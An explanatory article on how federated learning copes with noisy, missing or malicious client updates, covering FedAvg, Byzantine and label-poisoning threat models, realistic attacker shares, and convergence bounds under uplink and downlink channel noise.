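# Robustness of federated learning to noisy or unreliable client updates

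## What is federated learning, and how can a client's update go wrong?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. A central server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back an update, a list of numbers recording how its copy changed. The server averages the updates, adjusts the shared model and starts again. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name, as a way to learn from phone data that were too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre.

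The server cannot see the clients' data, so it has to take their updates largely on trust. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to stay unaffected by threats and adverse conditions, or to recover from them automatically, while still performing reliably. The survey is mostly about attackers, but a lost connection or a mislabelled photo can also spoil an update.

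Phone keyboards are the oldest large use of federated learning. Google now uses it to train every production language model in its Gboard keyboard that learns from users' typing (Xu and Zhang, *Synthetic and federated*, 2025). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple has used it for its keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri. The paper also describes a newer Google system in which phones upload encrypted examples and sealed hardware on the server does the training.

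Hospitals use federated learning because privacy rules restrict them from moving patient records. Fred Hutch (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Cancer AI Alliance was testing eight projects on records from four cancer centres. The National Cancer Institute's *Federated Learning* (2026) describes a US network that is adapting a medical language model, MedGemma, to match patients to clinical trials. But Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning in healthcare*, found that only 25 of 772 medical studies (3.2%) described a real deployment. Simulations include dropped connections only if the experimenter adds them.

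Banks seem to be at an even earlier stage. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, tested a federated fraud detector and found it twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The test took place in September 2025 with 13 banks, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*. It used ten million artificial transactions. A second phase was to use real ones, according to The Paypers' *Swift highlights how AI can reduce fraud levels on payments*.

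Researchers call training across many phones the cross-device setting and training across a group of institutions the cross-silo setting. Unlike a phone, an institution such as a hospital has staff who can check its data for faults.

### One round of FedAvg

The standard algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed. The review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* still treats it as the baseline.

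A model is a list of $d$ adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $w$. One of Google's early next-word predictors had about 1.4 million parameters, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), an account of the company's first production system. Training lowers the loss, a score for how badly the model's predictions fit the data. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

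Round $t$ then goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model $w_t$ to $n$ clients.
2. Each client copies $w_t$, draws a small random batch of its own examples and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on that batch. It replaces its copy $w$ with $w - \eta g$, where the step size $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. It does this $E$ times, with a new batch each time. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.
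3. Client $i$ uploads its update $\Delta_t^i$, the difference between its copy after $E$ steps and the model it received.
4. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\Delta_t^i, \qquad p_i = \frac{m_i}{m_1 + \dots + m_n}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of training examples on client $i$, so a client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. Clients can also send their whole local models for the server to average, which gives the same result because the weights $p_i$ add up to 1. Google's next-word predictor needed $T = 3{,}000$ rounds of two or three minutes each, and learned from the typing of 1.5 million users.

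Clients take multiple local steps per round to reduce communication, because a phone computes quickly but uploads slowly. McMahan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, which they split evenly among 100 clients. With 50 local steps per round, training reached 80% accuracy in 280 rounds. When each client instead sent a single gradient per round, it took 3,750 rounds.

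Averaging neural networks parameter by parameter doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random parameters and got a bad model. When both had started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg depends on this effect, so the server starts every round by sending clients the same model.

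### Why honest updates disagree

Two honest clients with flawless hardware still send different updates, partly because each trains on random batches. A gradient from ten messages will be too high in some parameters and too low in others, compared with the gradient from all 600 messages on the phone. These errors, called stochastic gradient noise, average to zero over many batches and are smaller when batches are larger. Every SGD run contains them, so training already copes with some zero-mean error even when nothing has gone wrong. McMahan and colleagues saw accuracy fluctuate when only one client took part in each round, and averaging over more clients smoothed out the fluctuations.

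The other reason is data heterogeneity, meaning that clients' data come from different distributions. Researchers also call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), for example, each institution saw only some types of fraud during local training. Hospitals differ in subtler ways. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) warn of "batch effects", systematic differences between sites that are hard to measure when nobody can compare the sites' records directly. A larger training batch does not help, because even the exact gradient over all of a client's data differs from the gradient over everyone's data.

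McMahan and colleagues measured how uneven client data slows training, using handwritten digits with 600 images on each of 100 clients. When they distributed the images at random, FedAvg with 300 local steps reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, it took 229 rounds. The version with a single gradient per round needed 626 rounds on the random split and 483 on the uneven one, so local training reduced the number of rounds 31-fold on the random split but only about twofold on the uneven one. Over its 300 local steps, a client that holds only threes and eights drifts towards a model of those two digits.

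That split was deliberately extreme, and heterogeneity does not always hurt. When each client held the lines of one speaking role from Shakespeare's plays, FedAvg needed 41 rounds, compared with 192 when the lines were shuffled across clients. McMahan and colleagues suspect that the few roles with many lines made long local training worthwhile.

### From the data to the server

McMahan and colleagues did not address clients that never respond or that send corrupted updates, but anyone who deploys a system has to deal with both. The server has limited control over the devices and the communication channels, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out, whereas the operator of a data centre controls nearly everything. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes non-malicious failures as generally less damaging than attacks, but potentially more common.

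When a phone helps train a recommendation model, its data may be flawed before training starts. The user may tap "not relevant" by accident, so the phone stores a wrong label. The inputs can also be poor, as when an app enlarges pictures from a low-resolution camera. The phone then correctly computes a gradient from bad data, and does so again whenever it trains on the same examples. A hospital can clean its records before training, but privacy restrictions make such cleaning unlikely across a fleet of phones.

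Next, software turns the raw data into training examples and runs the local steps. A bug that inverts the pixels of every image would be obvious to anyone who looked at the images, but the server's engineers cannot see them. Old software adds to the risk. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* describes phones whose training library was many months older than the version the engineers were using. About every three months, the engineers encountered an incompatible change that they could fix by rewriting the model's computation. Changes that needed complex workarounds were slightly less frequent. Faulty memory or a faulty processor can corrupt the arithmetic even when the software is correct.

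The next source of error is noise added deliberately to protect privacy. Someone who studies an update can sometimes work out what a person typed. Differential privacy is a guarantee that the output reveals little about any one person, and it requires noise. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes how Google clips each Gboard update, shortening it if it exceeds a set length, and adds random noise. How much the noise harms the model depends on who adds it. A trusted server can add it once, to the combined update. If clients do not trust the server and each adds its own, the noise has to be comparable in size to the signal, and averaging it out takes many clients.

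Errors can also arise in transmission, either on the uplink, from client to server, or on the downlink, from server to client. Ordinary digital connections detect damaged packets and resend them, so transmission errors mostly cause delay. Some proposed radio schemes send the parameters as analogue signals, so noise directly alters the received values. A downlink error affects the round earlier than an uplink error, because the client starts its local steps from the wrong model.

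The update may also arrive late or never. In Google's 2019 system, between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out of a round on average because of computation errors, network failures or no longer meeting the conditions for taking part (a phone had to be charging and on an unmetered network). The server therefore typically selected 130% of the devices it needed, which also let it discard stragglers (clients that finish late). The extra devices may not represent the same kinds of users as the missing ones. McMahan and colleagues note that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times, so the users missing at a given hour may differ from those present.

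Finally, somebody may tamper with the update on purpose. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the normal software computes the update from that data. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. Model poisoning gives the attacker at least as much power, since the attacker could directly send any update that poisoned data can produce. Researchers call a client that may send anything a Byzantine client. How many Byzantine clients a system must expect, and what they know, depends on the threat model.

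Each of these faults reaches the server either as a list of $d$ numbers that is somewhat off or as no list at all. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* raised the possibility that FedAvg is inherently robust to small amounts of noise. A very small example shows why that is plausible and where the robustness ends.

### Ten clients and one average

Suppose the model has one parameter and ten clients take part with equal weight. The correct update is 1 for every client, so the average should be 1.

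Let every client's update pick up independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each update is now nearly useless alone, with an error typically as large as the value itself. The average is much better. Some errors are positive and some negative, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32$$

With 100 clients, the error would be 0.1. If one of the ten clients drops out at random, the error rises only from 0.32 to 0.33. Unequal weights increase it more. In general, the error is $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$, where $p_i$ is client $i$'s weight, so it rises to 0.53 if one client holds half the data and the other nine share the rest equally.

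Averaging cancels out clients' errors only if the errors are independent. If ten clients all run the same faulty software and each update comes out 1 too high, the average is also 1 too high, and adding more clients with the same software will not change that.

If there is no noise but one of the ten clients is 1 too high in every round, perhaps because of a bug in how it prepares its data, the average is 1.1. This error of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.32 from noise, but it has the same sign every time. If updates simply added up, the total error after ten rounds would be about $0.32 \times \sqrt{10} = 1$ from independent noise and also 1 from the bias. After 100 rounds, it would be about 3.2 from the noise and 10 from the bias. In real training, the gradients from the sound clients counteract the bias as the model drifts, so the error need not grow forever, but the model then tends to settle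 at the wrong point, where the two cancel. Adding more clients helps only if the new ones are sound. When a fraction $\delta = f/n$ of clients is off by $b$, the average is off by $\delta b$, whether that means one client in ten or a hundred in a thousand.

In the last case, nine clients send 1 and the tenth sends 1,000, so the average is $(9 + 1{,}000)/10 = 100.9$. One flipped bit in the exponent of a stored number can cause this kind of error by accident. An attacker that knows the other nine updates can set the average to any value $a$ by sending $10a - 9$. For example, it can reverse the direction of training, from 1 to $-1$, by sending $-19$. If $n$ is larger, the attacker only has to send a number larger in magnitude. Averaging therefore shrinks independent noise and passes on a bias in proportion to the weight behind it, but it offers no protection against a value with no upper limit.

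The update of 1,000 is easy to spot, but the client that keeps sending 2 is harder to detect. If the noise is also present and follows the usual bell curve, about one honest client in six sends a value that high or higher in any given round. A server that can tell the clients apart could keep records, and over 100 rounds the offset would stand out clearly from the noise. However, the records wouldn't show whether the offset was a fault. A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients also sends updates that differ from everyone else's in the same direction every round, and those may be the updates that would help the shared model most.

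## What do the threat models assume about unreliable clients?

Every proof that training works despite bad updates depends on assumptions about how many clients send them, how wrong the updates can be, and what those clients know. Researchers call these assumptions a threat model, or a fault model if the bad updates are accidental.

In the definitions below, $\Delta_i$ is the update that client $i$ should deliver in a given round, and $e_i$ is the difference between what arrives and $\Delta_i$. $F_i(w)$ is the loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data, and $\nabla F_i(w)$ is its gradient. Double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. All clients have equal weight.

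### Errors that can reach every client

The mildest assumption is that noise disturbs every update but has no preferred direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_i] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|e_i\|^2 \le d\sigma^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many repetitions, and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance per parameter. The noise may affect all $n$ clients. No client is hostile, so the model needs no assumptions about attackers' knowledge or coordination. The errors must also be independent of each other to cancel as they did in the ten-client example. *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Communication* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes radio links this way, with one error in the server's average and another in each client's copy of the model. Adding clients does not shrink the error in the server's average, because that error enters after the averaging.

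A stricter model, which Ang and colleagues also use, limits only the length of the error:

$$\|e_i\| \le r$$

The direction of a client's error is unrestricted, so a guarantee must hold for the worst direction, as if an opponent who knew the model had chosen it. Every client can have such an error, and the errors can all point the same way. Averaging then does not cancel them, as with the ten clients that ran the same faulty software.

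In large models, a worst-case error can also do far more harm than random noise of the same length. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, but only about $\sigma$ of that lies along any one direction. A worst-case error of the same length can lie entirely along the most harmful direction. In Google's early next-word predictor, which had 1.4 million parameters, such an error would move the model about 1,200 times as far in that direction as random noise would.

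Updates can also go missing. Let $q_i$ be the probability that client $i$'s update arrives. If $q_i$ is the same for everyone and arrival has nothing to do with the update's content, the updates are missing at random. The average of those that arrive is noisier but still correct in expectation, whatever fraction is missing, as long as at least one gets through. If arrival depends on the data, the average is biased. With many clients it approaches

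$$\frac{\sum_i q_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

Suppose half the phones should send 1 and the other half 3, so the correct average is 2. If 90% of the first half reply but only 30% of the second, the server computes an average of 1.5. Adding more phones would not fix this error, even though every individual update is correct. Again there is no attacker, although many phones can drop out at once, as when a regional network fails.

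### Clients that send the wrong update

In the two remaining models, $f$ of the $n$ clients are bad and the other $n - f$ are honest, and the server is not told which are which. From here on, $F$ is the average loss of the honest clients.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study bad clients that run the training software correctly on wrongly labelled data. Their example is an organisation's email system in which some users mark spam as "non-spam" to spoil the filter. If $\tilde F_i$ is the loss on such a client's data, the model of bounded disturbance requires that for every bad client and every $w$

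$$\|\nabla \tilde F_i(w) - \nabla F(w)\| \le A$$

A limit $A$ exists because a label can change a gradient only so much. In softmax regression, a simple classifier that outputs one probability per class, each example's gradient is its input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1). That difference stays between $-1$ and 1 even if the label is wrong. For $K$ classes and non-negative inputs, such as pixel brightness, Peng and colleagues proved that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt{K}$ times the length of the longest average input on any client. They also measured $A$ while training small neural networks and found that it stayed bounded.

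The bounded-disturbance assumption does not restrict what bad clients know or whether they coordinate. One attack in the paper changes each label to the class to which the current model assigns the lowest probability, which requires access to the model. For plain averaging, the fraction of bad clients $\delta = f/n$ can be anything below 1, because they can move the average gradient by at most $\delta A$. This bound still holds at $\delta = 0.9$, although the error it allows may be too large to be useful.

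Byzantine clients have no such limit. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, let each of them send any list of $d$ numbers in any round. An algorithm is then $(n, f, \varepsilon)$-Byzantine resilient if, despite up to $f$ such clients, it outputs a model $\hat w$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(\hat w)\|^2 \le \varepsilon$$

A small gradient means that the honest clients' average loss is nearly flat at $\hat w$, so training has almost settled. The guarantee depends on the honest clients too. Their gradients must change smoothly with $w$, their stochastic gradient noise must have bounded variance, and their data cannot differ too much:

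$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|\nabla F_i(w) - \nabla F(w)\|^2 \le \zeta^2$$

The number of Byzantine clients must stay below $n/2$, where $n$ is the total number of clients. If five clients send 1 and five send $-1$, the server cannot tell from those numbers which five are honest. A client can be Byzantine without being malicious, for example if its processor produces garbage.

The guarantee holds for any numbers, so it covers bad clients that know every honest update and act together. Simulated attacks have to be more specific. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, distinguish attackers that have no access to the model, those that can inspect some version of it, perhaps an old one, and those that can inspect the current one. They expect attacks to be weaker when the bad clients do not collude. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack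 in which each compromised client prepares its updates without contacting the others. Some published attacks need the honest clients' updates, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss its own upload deadline.

### When the server samples clients

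A network of phones with few bad clients overall can still have a bad majority in a particular round, because the server picks only some of the clients. Allouah and colleagues point out that if the server picks one client per round, the chance of avoiding every bad client for $T$ rounds is only $(1-\delta)^T$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are bad. Larger samples are safer, but ten clients are still too few. If 10% of a large population is bad, at least half of a ten-client sample will be bad about once in 600 rounds, or about five times in a 3,000-round training run.

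Allouah and colleagues derived a sample size that is large enough. With $s$ clients per round, at most $k$ of them are bad in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $p$ if $\delta < k/s < 1/2$ and

$$s \ge \frac{\ln\frac{T}{1-p}}{D(k/s,\ \delta)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The function $D$ measures how far the tolerable fraction $a$ is from the true fraction $b$. For $\delta = 0.1$, $T = 3{,}000$ and $p = 0.99$, a sample of 27 clients satisfies the condition with $k = 13$. The required sample grows quickly as $\delta$ approaches one half.

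The calculation assumes that bad clients reply as often as honest ones, but they may reply more often. An attacker can run fake phones as software on a single machine, where they never lose power. If 10% of the selected clients are fakes that always reply and only half of the honest phones reply, the fakes supply 18% of the updates.

### Why a proof for one model need not cover another

A method that tolerates Byzantine clients does not necessarily tolerate milder faults. Channel noise, for example, affects every client's update. If any client whose update arrives with errors counts as faulty, then the number of faulty clients $f$ equals the total number of clients $n$, and a theorem that requires $f < n/2$ does not apply.

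One way around this is to count the noisy clients as honest and treat the channel noise as extra stochastic gradient noise. This can work for zero-mean noise on the uplink, but it weakens the robustness guarantee. The error that Allouah and colleagues allow a robust aggregation rule grows with the spread of the honest updates, and channel noise adds about $d\sigma^2$ to their average squared distance from the mean. For a model with millions of parameters, the guarantee can become too loose to be useful. On the downlink the approach generally fails, because each client computes its gradient at a noisy copy of the model, and the average of those gradients over the noise usually differs from the gradient at the correct model.

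In the other direction, a proof for zero-mean noise offers nothing against a single client that sends 1,000.

The bounded-disturbance and Byzantine models only partly overlap. The Byzantine model lets bad clients send anything, so its guarantees cover mislabelled clients as long as fewer than half of all clients are bad. If 60% of clients have wrong labels, no Byzantine guarantee is possible, but the $\delta A$ limit for plain averaging still holds.

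The goal under the Byzantine threat model is to train a model that works well for the honest clients and ignores the rest. An operator with unreliable phones usually wants the model to also work well for people whose phones rarely send updates. A robust aggregation rule cannot recover those missing updates by discarding outliers among the ones that arrive.

### How many clients are bad in practice?

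Attack papers used to assume that the attacker controlled a large share of the clients, often 20% or more. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues objected that 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, or rent or build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and could make more money by using the same access to steal passwords.

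Drawing on surveys and discussions among specialists, Shejwalkar and colleagues set the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. These are judgements about cost. Nobody had counted hijacked clients in a real system. Simulations with thousands of clients, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round, then gave these accuracies for plain averaging:

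| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems too favorable for model poisoning, which caused losses of nine or ten points on two of the three tasks when one client in 10,000 was compromised. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST. Its introduction gives the figures in the table, but its results section reports losses of about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning.

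Plain averaging still worked mainly because the server rarely picked a compromised client. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, this happens in about one round in 200. The attacker can then send an enormous update, which, according to the paper, stops all further learning. The scores understate this damage because they record the model's highest accuracy in any round, so a model that collapses halfway through training keeps its earlier score. An operator could recover that accuracy only by saving earlier versions of the model and noticing the collapse.

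The case for simple safeguards is stronger. Norm-bounding clips updates as Google does for Gboard, but without adding noise, and takes little more computation than averaging. With norm-bounding or either of two rules that need more computation, no attack at the practical limits reduced accuracy by more than about one point. Even with 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

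Later work has mostly questioned whether such low percentages apply outside the largest and best-protected apps. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept that an attacker can take over fewer than 1% of real clients, and that Gboard and Siri can keep out fake ones. (Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) Apps built on less secure third-party software may not be able to keep fake clients out, and in those apps they could exceed 10%. The researchers estimate that 100 compromised clients cost $10,000 and 100 fake ones $100, assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app.

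They also tested a mixture, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to generate artificial images for many fake clients. The simulation used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 original clients, and the server took the median of each parameter instead of the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues had measured 84.2% accuracy for the median in the same setting without an attack. When fakes with no real data made up 20% of the clients, accuracy fell to 32.8%. Five compromised clients and 244 fakes using the artificial images, at a cost of $500, lowered it to 11.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Norm-bounding also did poorly, with 52.5% accuracy against 10% fakes under its tighter limit.

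One bad client makes up a large share of a small federation. It is 10% of a group of ten hospitals, and it would be 25% of the four cancer centres in the Cancer AI Alliance. Every institution normally takes part in every round, so client sampling offers no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered model poisoning unrealistic in this setting because contracts bind the institutions and professionals maintain their software. They simulated only data poisoning by a small share of the institutions' users, and it had no effect. However, a hospital that misunderstands a diagnostic code can mislabel all its own records without any intruder. Peng and colleagues tested a closer case, in which one client in ten flipped its labels. When each client held only one class, every aggregation rule they tried lost accuracy.

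The most recent evidence supports part of the original criticism. Chen and colleagues reviewed 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 listed no protection against poisoning. They propose testing with 1% to 10% malicious clients, which is 10 to 100 times the 2021 limit for data poisoning. Their proposed tests also include random selection, uneven data, slow devices and dropped connections. The published results cover only backdoor attacks, which make a model misclassify inputs that contain a chosen trigger. Under the proposed conditions, several of these attacks became weak or erratic on tabular data, while others still worked well on images and text. The results do not show how much a Byzantine attack would lower overall accuracy.

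Chen and colleagues may also overstate how much random selection helps. They put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001% when the server picks 10% of clients each round, but that is the chance of picking one particular client five times in a row. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten each round, the chance that at least one malicious client takes part is 67% in a single round and about 13% in all of five consecutive rounds.

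Assuming that only a tiny fraction of clients are hijacked is therefore reasonable for an app like Gboard, but not for an open platform or a group of ten hospitals. The assumption also doesn't cover accidents, because the 2021 limits are based on the cost of breaking into phones, and a faulty software release reaches every phone that installs it.

### Which model fits which cause?

| Cause | Closest model | Clients it can reach | Where the match is poor |
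|---|---|---|---|
| Radio fading | Zero-mean noise if the receiver corrects for the fading; worst-case error of bounded size if it misjudges the channel | All | A deep fade can lose the update completely |
| Noise added for privacy | Zero-mean noise | All, if each client adds its own | Clipping before the noise can introduce a bias |
| Careless labelling | Bounded disturbance | Any number | Random mistakes partly cancel, so the worst case may be too pessimistic |
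| Flat battery | Missing updates | Any phone away from a charger | Charging habits may go with language or location, so the loss is often not random |
| Faulty software release | Bounded disturbance if the error has a limit, otherwise Byzantine | Every client with that version | No Byzantine guarantee holds if half or more install it |
| Hijacked phone | Byzantine | Probably very few in a well-protected app | Real attackers usually know less than the model allows |
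| Fake accounts | Byzantine | Possibly more than 10% on an open platform | Fakes may reply more often than real phones, which raises their share of the updates |

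## How much channel noise can training tolerate?

A digital link adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct a limited number of errors. If there are too many, the receiver requests the packet again or discards it. Noise therefore causes delays, uses energy and sometimes loses a whole update, but the numbers that arrive are correct. An analogue link has no such protection, because the strength of the radio signal is proportional to the number itself. It saves bandwidth, though, especially if devices transmit at the same time and the channel adds their signals. Most theory about noisy federated learning concerns analogue links.

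### Effective noise

Wei and Shen (2021), in *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, do not model a particular radio. They combine everything that goes wrong between sender and receiver, including imperfect channel estimates, into one random error per link, the effective noise. In round $t$, client $i$ receives a disturbed model and the server receives a disturbed update:

$$\hat w_t^i = w_t + \nu_t^i, \qquad \hat\Delta_t^i = \Delta_t^i + e_t^i$$

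Both errors have mean zero. Their powers, summed over all $d$ parameters, are $N^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\nu_t^i\|^2$ on the downlink and $U^2 = \mathbb{E}\|e_t^i\|^2$ on the uplink.

Suppose the server amplifies the model by $\sqrt{P}$ before sending it, and the channel adds noise $z$. The client divides what it receives by $\sqrt{P}$, which leaves an error of $z/\sqrt{P}$, so doubling the transmit power $P$ halves the effective noise power. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, and engineers give it in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong, and at 20 dB it is a hundred times as strong.

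### What noise does to gradient descent

Upadhyay and Hashemi (2023), in *Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning*, start from a simplified case with one gradient step per round:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,[\,g(w_t + \nu_t) + e_t\,]$$

Here $g$ is a stochastic gradient whose noise has variance at most $V$. The loss $F$ must be $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves, but it need not be convex. The step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$. The proof has five steps.

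1. Smoothness limits the loss after a step: $F(w_{t+1}) \le F(w_t) + \nabla F(w_t)\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t) + \frac{L}{2}\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|^2$.
2. Insert the update and average over the noise. The uplink noise vanishes from the middle term because its mean is zero. It survives only in the squared term, where it contributes $\frac{\eta^2 L}{2}U^2$. Stochastic gradient noise behaves the same way and contributes $\frac{\eta^2 L}{2}V$.
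3. The downlink noise is inside the gradient, so it does not vanish. The middle term is now $-\eta\,\nabla F(w_t)\cdot\nabla F(w_t+\nu_t)$. For any vectors, $-a\cdot b = \frac12(\|a-b\|^2 - \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2)$, and by smoothness the two gradients differ by at most $L\|\nu_t\|$. The downlink noise therefore contributes up to $\frac{\eta}{2}L^2N^2$.
4. The $\|b\|^2$ part outweighs what is left of the squared term when $\eta \le 1/L$, so both can go. This leaves $\mathbb{E}F(w_{t+1}) \le \mathbb{E}F(w_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}L^2N^2 + \frac{\eta^2L}{2}(U^2+V)$.
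5. Add up $T$ such inequalities and divide by $\eta T/2$. With $F^*$ as the lowest possible loss,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\eta T} + \eta L V + \eta L\,U^2 + L^2N^2$$

More rounds shrink the first term and smaller steps shrink the next two, but neither affects the last. With $L = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and both noise powers equal to 1, the uplink term is 0.01 and the downlink term is 1.

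The difference arises because downlink noise moves the point at which the client computes its gradient. Take a model with one parameter $w$ whose loss is lowest at 0. The slope is $w$ to the left of 0 and $0.1w$ to the right. Each client receives the model either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. When the server's model is at 0, half the clients compute a slope of 0.1 and half compute $-1$. The average is $-0.45$, so training moves the model to the right. It settles near 0.82, where the two slopes cancel. More rounds, more clients or smaller steps will not return it to 0. Uplink noise alone would leave the model fluctuating around 0, and smaller steps would keep it closer.

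The bound is an upper limit, and downlink noise is not always worse than uplink noise. If the loss is a parabola, the slopes at $w+1$ and $w-1$ average exactly to the slope at $w$. With the same numbers as before, uplink and downlink noise then each add about 0.005 to the average squared gradient in the long run. The extra harm from downlink noise comes from curvature that varies with $w$, as it does in neural networks.

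### Two problems with the FedAvg theorem

Upadhyay and Hashemi extend the result to FedAvg with $E$ local steps and $s$ randomly chosen clients per round. They do not limit how much the clients' data differ. With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the squared gradient is of the order

$$\frac{1}{E}\sqrt{\frac{s}{T}}\,V + \frac{U^2}{E^2\sqrt{sT}} + N^2$$

The uplink term fades as training goes on, while the downlink term stays.

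However, the proof does not match the algorithm. The algorithm adds the uplink noise to the uploaded difference at full size, whereas the proof multiplies the noise by $\eta$, as if clients uploaded their summed gradients and the server applied the step size afterwards. Redoing the simple derivation with full-size noise changes the uplink term from $\eta L U^2$ to $LU^2/\eta$. In the numerical example, the uplink term becomes 100 and the downlink term is 1, which reverses their order. In the FedAvg bound, the uplink term would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, because the steps get smaller while the noise stays the same size.

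Uplink noise is still mild when clients send differences over a link that holds the SNR constant instead of the noise power. A client's difference is $\eta$ times a sum of gradients, so at constant SNR the noise power $U^2$ is proportional to $\eta^2$, and $LU^2/\eta$ is again proportional to $\eta$.

The paper also proposes a schedule that reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{t}$ on the uplink and $t$ on the downlink (or $E^2t$, allowing for local steps). It does not make clear whether these factors apply to the noise's amplitude or to its power, which is the amplitude squared. The bounds fit power, because if $N^2$ falls as $1/t$, its average over $T$ rounds is about $(\ln T)/T$, which is negligible next to the $1/\sqrt{T}$ term. The experiments start from noise with standard deviation 0.2 on every parameter, but the description does not specify which quantity the schedule reduces. If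 it is the standard deviation, the noise fell faster than the theorem requires, which made the test easier.

In those experiments, constant noise kept models from converging on several image datasets, and the schedule brought them close to noise-free training. Downlink noise usually did more damage than uplink noise, although the two curves eventually overlapped on handwritten characters from 1,000 clients. The linear regression experiment used a quadratic loss, a step size of 0.0035 and five local steps. With those settings, the printed algorithm would let through all of the uplink noise but only about 2% of the downlink noise's amplitude. The paper nevertheless reports that downlink noise did more damage, so the simulation probably did not follow the printed algorithm.

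### Bit errors show the same asymmetry

Better evidence comes from digital links with uncorrected errors. In *How Robust is Federated Learning to Communication Error?*, Qu, Song and colleagues (2023) flipped random bits in the transmitted parameters to find out how many errors training could tolerate. A radio uses less energy if it can leave some errors uncorrected.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the range of the numbers, the largest minus the smallest. Flipping the leading bit moves a value by half the range, the next bit by a quarter, and so on. The squares of these fractions add up to one third, so if each bit flips with probability $B$, the noise power is about $d\,B\,\text{range}^2/3$. From this, Qu and colleagues derived how the tolerable error rates on the two links compare:

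$$B_{\text{down}} = \frac{B_{\text{up}}}{2n}\left(\frac{\text{range}(\Delta)}{\text{range}(w)}\right)^2$$

Their bounds contain the noise power divided by $\eta$, which agrees with the correction above.

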